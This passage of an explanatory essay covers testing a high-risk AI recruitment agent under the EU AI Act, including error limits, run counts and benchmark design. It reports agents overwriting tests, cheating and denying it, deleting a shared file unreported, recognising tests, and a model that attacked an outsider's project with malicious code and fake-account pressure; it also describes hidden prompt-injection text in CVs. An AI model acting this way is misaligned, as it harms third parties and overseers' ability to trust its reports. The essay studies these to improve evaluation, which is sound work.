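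Article 41 gives the Commission a stronger substitute. If the standards bodies miss a deadline or deliver inadequate work, and the Commission doesn't expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period, it can write "common specifications" itself. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as under a harmonised standard. A provider that uses its own solution instead must justify that it is at least equivalent.

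Common specifications could standardize the form of the evidence, though they could hardly set one maximum error rate for every high-risk use. For recruitment, they might define a wrongful rejection, set a minimum level of statistical confidence, and require separate results for men and women. Two providers' figures would then be comparable even if their error limits differed.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It valued the consensus that standards bodies can reach and preferred to consider guidance for the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards deficient. This order of preference is reasonable, except that it doesn't address standards that are never finished. Guidance would help a provider explain its choices, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

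### Who takes part in writing the standards

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying. The group had counted 143 members of the joint committee on AI. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025).

The Commission disputed this picture, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may use different categories, since an independent consultant could be counted as industry or not. Outsiders can't check this, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that the work needs technical knowledge from industry, and that drafts have no legal effect until the Commission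 has reviewed and cited them.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Two days later her office publicized the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

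The criticism matters for pass marks because an acceptable rate of wrongful rejections depends on whose interests count. Those errors harm applicants, few of whom will pay to read a draft standard. Publishing the drafts and the experts' affiliations would let applicants' representatives object before a weak test became accepted.

### Choosing a maximum rate of wrongful rejections

The recruitment agent's provider first has to define a wrongful rejection. The simplest definition is that the person met every stated requirement and the agent turned them away before the employer had considered them. The provider then has to decide whether to divide the number of wrongful rejections by all applications or only by the qualified ones. If 10,000 of the 50,000 applicants meet the requirements, 250 wrongful rejections are 0.5% of all applications but 2.5% of the qualified ones. The second rate is more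 informative, because more unqualified applicants would lower the first without any improvement in the agent. A provider that declares only the 0.5% should at least state the number of qualified applicants beside it.

The limit could come from a comparison with people. The provider gives 1,000 past applications to the employer's recruiters, who screen them at their normal speed, and a separate panel checks the rejections. If the recruiters wrongly reject 12 people, or 1.2%, the provider can argue that an agent below that rate leaves applicants no worse off than before. This limit would be easy to explain to an authority, but it permits up to 600 wrongful rejections a year. Mistakes also tend to differ from one recruiter to the next, but an agent that misreads a foreign diploma may do so at every employer that uses it, so the same applicant is rejected each time. The agent should therefore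 probably do considerably better than the recruiters.

Comparing an agent with rival products fits Article 8's duty to consider the state of the art. If similar agents wrongly reject 0.3% of applicants, a limit of 1.2% is hard to defend, no matter how often recruiters make the same mistake. Such figures are currently hard to find. Providers will have to declare accuracy in their instructions once the rules apply, but each may define it differently.

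A third approach starts from the harm and is closest to the draft risk management standard, which treats risk as the probability and severity of harm. If one in ten qualified applicants would have got the job, 250 wrongful rejections a year mean that about 25 people miss out on a job. Stating the harm this way makes the provider consider what it is accepting, but it doesn't determine a pass mark. The provider also profits from a lenient mark that harms applicants. Consulting trade unions or applicants' groups, and recording their objections, would make the provider's judgment more credible.

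The provider could also ask how low the rate can go. Suppose an agent working alone would wrongly reject 500 people a year, and the provider has it refer its least certain rejections to a recruiter. Referring 2,500 cases cuts the wrongful rejections to 200, and referring another 2,500 cuts them to 150. At ten minutes a case, the first batch takes about 83 minutes of work for each wrongful rejection prevented, and the second takes more than eight hours. A provider might stop after the first batch and set its limit at 0.4%. It should expect an argument under Article 9, because referring the second batch is also technically feasible.

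Of these, the lowest rate the provider can feasibly reach seems the easiest to defend under the act, with the recruiters' rate as a ceiling for the agent. Before running the tests, the provider should record whichever limit it chooses, its reasons and the options it rejected. How many runs it needs to prove the rate is a separate decision.

An overall limit can hide unequal treatment. If 30,000 applicants are men and 20,000 are women, an agent that wrongly rejects 30 men and 170 women meets the 0.4% limit exactly, but it wrongly rejects women at more than eight times the rate of men. The provider therefore also needs a limit on the difference between groups. That limit is harder to relax, because other laws prohibit discrimination in hiring, whatever the AI Act's standards end up containing.

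The provider should set the permitted rate for some errors at zero. For example, the agent might reject a candidate whose interview it has already booked. Ordinary software can check the calendar before each rejection goes out and block the message if it finds a booking. When a simple check outside the model can prevent an error, a provider would struggle to justify tolerating even a 0.1% error rate.

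## Designing tests of what the agent does

Once the recruitment agent's limits are on record, its provider needs a test that would show whether the agent exceeds them. The AI Act leaves the design of that test to the provider. Researchers have learned a lot about how tests of agents go wrong, mostly by finding faults in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that AI companies use to compare their models.

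### Listing the agent's actions

The list should start from the agent's permissions, because the product description covers only what the provider intends the agent to do. The typical recruitment agent that Nannini and colleagues describe connects to applicant-tracking software, a calendar, an email system and an internal staff database. For each connection, the provider writes down everything the agent's account allows. A calendar account that can create appointments can often delete them too, and an email account that can write to applicants can usually write to anyone.

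The provider notes beside each action whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it. A booking affects the candidate and the hiring manager, and perhaps a colleague who wanted the same room. The list might include 30 or 40 actions. If the agent doesn't need one of them, the provider can withdraw the permission for it and has one less action to test.

### Turning hazards into scenarios

A scenario is a complete starting situation: an application, the job's requirements, and the initial state of the calendar and inbox. A hazard such as "the agent sends one applicant's details to another" can't be run as a test because it doesn't specify a starting situation. A scenario that tests for it could have two applicants named Anna Kowalska apply for the same job on the same day.

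| Action | Hazard | Scenario | What the tester should find afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an application | Follows instructions that the applicant hid in it | A weak application with white text telling the model to rank it first | The same rank as without the hidden text |
| Ranks applicants | Misjudges an unfamiliar diploma | One application in two versions, with equivalent diplomas from different countries | The same result for both versions |
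| Books an interview | Books it twice | The calendar times out halfway through | One new appointment and no change to older ones |
| Sends an email | Reveals one applicant's details to another | Two applicants with the same name | Each message at the right address, with only that person's details |
| Sends a rejection | Rejects someone whose file it couldn't read | A damaged CV | No rejection, and a note to a recruiter |

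The provider's risk register supplies many of the hazards to test, and complaints about other agents can supply more. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on public sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labeled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions. Nobody verified the reports, and the people who post on those sites are probably not typical users, so a provider can't use the percentages to estimate how often its own agent will misbehave. Testers can still use the reports to write scenarios. In a test for overeagerness, a hiring manager might ask the agent to "tidy up the shortlist", and the tester would check whether the agent sent anyone a rejection.

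If the agent fails 6 of 200 scenarios written from hazards, that 3% depends on how difficult the tester made them, so it isn't a failure rate for ordinary work. To estimate that rate, the provider needs a second set of scenarios drawn at random from past applications, with the calendar and inbox restored to how they looked at the time. The hazard set still shows whether the agent fails in situations the provider already has reason to fear, some of which may come up only once in several thousand applications.

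### Building an environment with working tools

The agent has to be able to act during the test, so the provider sets up a calendar that accepts and refuses bookings, an email server that stores messages without delivering them, and a copy of the applicant database. The provider should test the agent it will sell, with the final instructions, tools and permissions, because testing the underlying model alone would not show their effects.

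Real differences between versions of an agent are easy to confuse with chance variation in their scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates the two statistically, using 2,160 runs of each task, and calculates how many runs a reliable average needs. Under the standard formula, an average needs four runs per version to reach the usual reliability threshold of 0.8 if half the variation in scores comes from real differences between versions, and 16 runs if only a fifth does.

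*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the known faults in test environments. They wrote a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, meaning that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it. Seven had problems with outcome validity, meaning that the final check didn't reliably show whether the agent had done the task. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

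The SWE-Lancer benchmark tests agents on paid programming jobs. Its test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could score 100% without completing any jobs by replacing each test with one that always passes. Faults in a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 web browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

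The checklist is easy to apply to the recruitment agent. The provider should reset the calendar and inbox after every run, so that one run's bookings don't affect the next. It should freeze the version of each tool. For every scenario, it should write a short script that carries out a correct solution, to prove that one exists. If the agent fails all the easy scenarios or passes only the hard ones, the fault is more likely in the test than in the agent.

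An agent tested on past applications can look up the recruiters' decisions in the database and copy them without reading the CVs. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, for which researchers audited 1,518 runs individually. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The recruitment agent's provider can prevent this copying by deleting the old decisions and anything written after them, such as a note congratulating the new employee.

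If an employer will run several copies of the agent that share notes, the test should include several copies too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, counting an agent as cheating if it got past an automated check without doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. For example, a recruitment agent might discover that marking an application "incomplete" clears it from the queue. In tests of single agents, this could look like a rare lapse, but copies that read each other's notes might all adopt it.

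### Judging a run by the state it leaves behind

After each run, a program compares the calendar, the outbox and the database with what they should contain, because the agent's own summary is poor evidence. An agent may mistakenly report that it booked an interview when the booking had failed, and some agents also misreport their own cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

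A test that checks only the final state can pass an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found this error in τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than a working agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The recruitment test could contain the same error. When no interview slot is free, the agent should book nothing and tell the hiring manager. If the program checks only the calendar, an agent that crashes on opening the application will pass.

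A good check accepts every correct outcome. If the agent is scheduling an interview, for example, two different slots may both be fine. The check also covers records that the agent had no reason to change. Comparing the whole calendar before and after the run would catch a displaced interview, which a search for the new appointment would miss.

Even a complete comparison misses forbidden steps along the way, such as opening an applicant's medical file. The log of tool calls would record them, but someone has to find the entries. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes a way to automate this search for programming tasks. The tester builds a shortcut into the task that leaves a trace, so that a program, rather than a person or another AI, can identify every agent that takes it. For the recruitment agent, the provider could put an invented medical file in the applicant's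 folder and record each time the agent opens it. The method detects only the shortcuts that the tester planted.

Some outcomes take judgment to assess. No program can establish from the outbox whether a rejected applicant met the requirements. If the agent rejects 3,600 of 4,000 past applicants, a panel that spends ten minutes on each rejection needs 600 hours. An AI judge would be far cheaper, but the provider should first measure it against the panel on a smaller set, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. If the judge catches only eight in ten of the wrongful rejections that the panel catches, nine detected cases probably mean about eleven wrongful rejections in total.

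### How many runs the provider needs

Suppose one of the provider's limits is that the agent may reveal an applicant's details to someone else in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving for *p* gives approximately

upper bound = 3 / *n*

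Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 50,000 applications a year, an agent that passes could still reveal the details of up to 50 people. To lower that limit to five, the provider would need 30,000 such runs.

The word "independent" causes most of the trouble. A provider with 300 scenarios may be tempted to run each one ten times and report 3,000 runs. But if the agent handles a scenario correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the second run adds less information than a new scenario would. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. At zero, the result of one run gives no information about the next run of the same scenario, and at one the results always match. With *m* runs of each scenario, the total is worth only

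effective runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The denominator comes from the variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). The paper is about people's ratings of AI output, but the formula applies to any clustered observations. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 5.5. The 3,000 runs are then equivalent to about 545 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

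| Test without failures, at a correlation of 0.5 | Total runs | Effective runs | Upper bound | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, 10 runs each | 3,000 | 545 | 0.55% | 275 |
| 300 scenarios, 100 runs each | 30,000 | 594 | 0.51% | 253 |
| 3,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 50 |
| 30,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Repeating each scenario ten times as often barely helps. With 300 scenarios and this correlation, no number of repeats can give more information than 600 independent runs. Adding new scenarios helps much more, and they take little work to produce if they come from past applications and a program can check the results.

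These figures are approximate, because the formula describes the variance of an average and the provider is using it to adjust a bound on rare events. The correlation is also hard to estimate, because a test with no failures can't be used to tell whether failures cluster. The provider has to take the correlation from earlier versions of the agent that did fail, or assume a high one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends averaging the runs of each task and computing the uncertainty from those averages, because pooling all the runs treats them as independent.

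### Long runs

The provider also has to test runs as long as the real ones. Filling a vacancy, from the first application to the last interview, might take the agent 50 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of ten-step runs will be free of mistakes, but only about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) of 50-step runs will be. For 99% of 50-step runs to be free of mistakes, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time, or fail about once in 5,000 steps.

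Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation suggests. An agent may notice that a booking failed and try again, so a mistake doesn't always spoil the outcome. But an early mistake can cause later ones, as when the agent misreads the job's requirements and then ranks every applicant against the wrong list. Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring complete runs.

Long runs also give an agent more occasions to skip work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as leaving out a verification step. Some tasks are chained, and the length of the chain stands in for the length of a job. A recruitment test could similarly have the agent process 40 applications in one session and compare the care it takes over the first ten and the last ten.

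### What repeated runs reveal

Repeating the same test case does little to narrow the bound on the failure rate, but it shows whether an applicant's result depends on chance. One agent might reject the same 20 out of 100 qualified people every time, while another might give each of the 100 a one-in-five chance of rejection. Both are wrong 20% of the time. The first has a fault that an engineer may be able to find and repair, perhaps a problem with one kind of diploma. The second is arbitrary, so an applicant who resubmitted the same CV could get a different answer.

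Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They define consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and average it over tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures, but four successes in five score 0.36. The first of the two recruitment agents would score 1 and the second about 0.36, although their accuracy is identical.

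The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant. In the airline part of τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds, which is fairly close to what the recruitment agent does. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the tools' data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

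Over those two years, reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, even though newer models solved considerably more of the tasks. Models that could do a task often failed to do it consistently. Most coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many still gave different results when the same instructions were worded differently. This matters particularly in recruitment, because applicants can describe the same experience in different words. The provider could reword each CV in its test five ways and check whether the decision changes.

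On the airline tasks, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The overall reliability score excludes rule-breaking because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

Smaller models in the study were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a more capable agent will not necessarily be more consistent. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but the models were well short of that. The results are limited because the team used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, relied on an AI judge to identify violations, and covered no models released since the middle of the year. Still, Rabanser and colleagues make a recommendation that would suit the AI Act well: an organization should set minimum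 levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work, and should set them higher for an agent whose actions nobody reviews.

### Comparing the results with the threshold

Suppose the limit for wrongful rejections is 0.4% and the provider runs the agent once on each of 4,000 different past applications. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's true rate is below the limit, the provider can accept at most nine wrongful rejections. An agent with a true rate of 0.2% would pass this test about 72% of the time.

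When the agent fails, the provider should repair it and test again, but repeated attempts weaken the result. An agent whose true rate is exactly 0.4% has about a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. Over ten attempts with fresh applications, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. A file that contains only the tenth test looks the same as one from a provider that passed the first time. The provider should therefore number its attempts in advance and keep all the results.

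If the engineers keep reusing the same 4,000 applications, they will gradually fit the agent to them. To avoid this, they can use one set while they work on the agent and keep another for the final test. The panel's 600 hours of labeling make this expensive, and a small company may find the labeling a heavier burden than the test runs.

### Gray Swan's measurements of cheating

Results from an outside tester show how much agents can differ. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks tests 20 models on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

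*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes test scenarios set in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent must free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

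| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, on the same tasks. So a tester can measure at least this kind of behavior and distinguish systems by it. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The company may have changed its methods between models, but an assessor probably couldn't have predicted the gap from its quality management procedures.

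The recruitment agent's provider could use these figures when choosing a model, but it would still need its own test. Gray Swan tests models on its own tasks, without the provider's instructions, tools or permissions. It sensibly keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but the provider therefore can't check whether any of them resembles recruitment. A test for cheating would also miss honest mistakes, such as misreading a foreign diploma. If the test defined cheating narrowly, it would miss many of the complaints collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild too, since the paper's classifier classed only 6% of them as cheating. Gray Swan's definition is wider and would also cover some of the destructive actions in those complaints.

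Tests are also limited by their precision. According to Faisal, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. That is precise enough to distinguish it from Grok 4.7, but a provider with a limit of 0.4% needs a far larger test.

An agent's cheating rate can also vary widely between sets of scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from another benchmark, still in development, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. A cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks. A separate difficulty is that Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested.

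Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A provider that tests its own agent has a stronger interest in the result than Gray Swan does.

### Whether there are too many situations to sample

The bound of 3/*n* doesn't depend on how many situations an agent can meet. A poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a country of 80 million as in one of 8 million, and for the same reason 3,000 random applications support the same bound whether the possible applications number a million or are endless. The most common objection, that a few thousand runs cover practically none of the unlimited situations an agent can meet, therefore fails as an argument against sampling in general. The sample does have to come from the same population as the future cases.

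The objection is much stronger where that condition fails. Next year's applicants may use a new CV format or apply for jobs that the employer has never advertised. Some will also look for weaknesses on purpose. If one of them finds hidden text that moves an application to the top and posts it online, thousands may copy it within a week. A random sample of last year's applications would not include that text, so the provider also needs people who try to manipulate the agent.

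Very rare failures are also impractical to test for. To show that a disastrous error happens less than once in a million applications, the provider would need about three million runs without that error. For such errors, it should rely on restricting the agent's permissions. An agent that can send messages only to the address on the application can't send an applicant's details to a stranger, whatever its inputs.

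The remaining errors are rare, serious and within the agent's permissions. For example, rejecting the best candidate of the year uses the same permission as any other rejection. The provider can reduce the harm from such errors by holding rejections for a day or sending doubtful ones to a recruiter, whose reliability then needs testing too. Testing can't show that these errors won't happen, so the provider should include them in the residual risk it records under Article 9.

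## Checking whether test results hold in real use

The recruitment agent could pass 4,000 runs in a copy of the employer's software and still behave differently when the employer uses it. The test setting may lack something that the agent encounters in real use, or the model may recognize the test and act differently. If an assessor only asked the model what it would do, its answers may also not match its behavior.

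### What a copy of the employer's software leaves out

In the provider's copy, the calendar doesn't change while the agent works. At the employer, managers add and cancel meetings all day, so a slot that was free when the agent looked may be taken by the time it books. The test email server also receives no replies from candidates asking for another date, so the test can't show whether the agent handles such replies badly.

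Testers can add some of this with a script that fills slots at random moments and a second AI model that plays the candidates. But these methods produce only the kinds of trouble that someone thought of, and an AI playing a candidate probably writes clearer emails than most people do.

A test copy can also hide a fault by making the wrong action harder than it would be in real use. Suppose the test server blocks email to all outside addresses. An agent that tries to ask a candidate's current boss for a reference gets an error message and gives up. A tester who looks only at the outbox will find no fault. The tester should therefore count attempts as well as completed actions.

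### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test that was closer to real use than AISI intended. Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated company network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive. AISI gave models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure the most that models can do.

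*Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model followed the rules at first but stopped following them when its attempts on the network failed. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the model was still applying pressure when it used up its budget and the run ended.

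This was the most severe of several cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), found 19 instances in 122 attempts across all the agents being tested, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July.

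Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. If the model was mistaken, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI did not yet know when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

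### Replaying the incident with better information

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the transcript with a summary of the work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

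From there they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI simulated the model's tool responses, so nothing reached the internet. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test at the same point in the task.

The clarifications improved Mythos 5's answers but didn't change its behavior. With about four of them, it called the attack harmful and out of scope more often than not, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%).

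Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues think "motivated reasoning" is the likely cause in Mythos 5. They listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one favored the conclusion that let the task continue. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is also true of many human developers' projects. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Deutscher, suggest a kind of "momentum", in which the model's notes and earlier actions imply that someone has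 already approved what it is doing. The two explanations seem compatible, and nobody outside Anthropic has the information about the model's training that might settle the matter.

These results come from hacking challenges run with safeguards off, and the researchers offer no evidence that they extend to other work. A recruitment agent has a much tamer job, but it too works through long tasks and meets obstacles, such as a full calendar, that it can sometimes get past in ways that disadvantage someone who isn't involved.

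### What an assessor can learn by asking

An assessor could ask the recruitment agent whether it may move another candidate's interview. The question takes a minute, and the answer is easy to record. A wrong answer reveals a fault, but a correct one is weak evidence of how the agent will act, because Mythos 5 also gave correct answers about attacks that it then carried out.

Questionnaires for the provider have a similar weakness, since a provider can truthfully report that it bans the agent from moving interviews even if the agent ignores the ban. The assessor should turn the question into a scenario by filling the calendar, asking for an interview this week and observing what the agent does.

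Some of these scenarios should begin partway through a task. If Anthropic's hypothesis is right, a test that always starts with an empty history will miss failures that build up over earlier steps. For example, the provider could give the agent a summary of three failed attempts to find a slot and let it continue from there.

### When a model recognizes a test

In 2025, models could already tell tests from real use fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

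That study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. An assessor also needs to know whether models recognize tests without being asked, and whether this changes their behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues examined both questions in a larger experiment. They wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a target in scope and a history of failed attempts, and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the tools' responses were fabricated.

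| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Runs stating that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Tests can overstate or understate the danger when a model thinks it is being tested. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it wouldn't do to real people. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret, although its attacks were outside the task's scope either way. A model may also behave well because it suspects its good behavior is being tested. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but also suspected such a test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is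 real.

Searching a model's reasoning for suspicions that it is being tested probably undercounts them. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named such a test 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the answer, so the true figure could be anywhere between 2% and 45%.

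A model may write that it is in a simulation when it isn't. OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. AISI therefore recommends that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. That seems right for the recruitment agent too. If it sends an applicant's medical details to a stranger in a test, its provider shouldn't dismiss the run because the agent wrote that the stranger looked invented.

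GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero in the table, but their scores might have differed with an easier target. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly citing practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

After its own pre-release tests, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behavior "roughly comparable" to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, while noting that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. On AISI's scenarios, however, Mythos 5 scored 60% and Opus 4.8 scored 8%. Part of that difference may be an artifact, because Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often in longer runs. Still, a general assessment of a model's conduct can miss a large difference in one kind of situation. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm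 from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the disclosures about behavior in cybersecurity tests.

Clean results from a simulation can also have several explanations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in simulated laboratory work and found no confirmed sabotage. Discussing this work, UK AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

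### How car regulators dealt with the same problem

Regulators have approved products based on misleading tests before. Car makers used to prove compliance with emissions limits in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in about 482,000 diesel cars that detected this test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy a year earlier by driving cars on the road with portable instruments.

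Many diesel cars without software that recognized the test also polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, because the European test cycle was gentler than real driving. In October 2015 the European Commission put the average discrepancy for diesel cars at 400%.

The EU kept the laboratory test and added one on public roads, compulsory for new models from September 2017. The road test is less repeatable because traffic and weather vary, so the law allowed a margin. At first, a car could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. For new models from 2020, the margin fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit.

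The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect the test, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Also, a portable instrument measures nitrogen oxides directly, while a panel of people is needed to establish that a rejection was wrong. But the EU's solution of testing in both settings and deciding in advance how far the results may differ could still work for AI agents.

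### Testing under real-world conditions

The AI Act has no equivalent of the compulsory road test. Under Article 9, a provider's testing "may include" testing in real-world conditions, and Article 60 sets out how providers of Annex III systems can run such tests before release. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not Article 60, which has applied since August 2026.

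The provider first submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The provider also registers the test. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can inspect without notice, and the provider has to report serious incidents.

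Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without disadvantage and have their data deleted. These protections are sensible, given how AISI's test ended for one software maintainer, but they limit what the provider can learn. Applicants who distrust AI may decline, and someone who has hidden instructions in a CV is unlikely to volunteer. Others may consent only because they want the job and are afraid to refuse.

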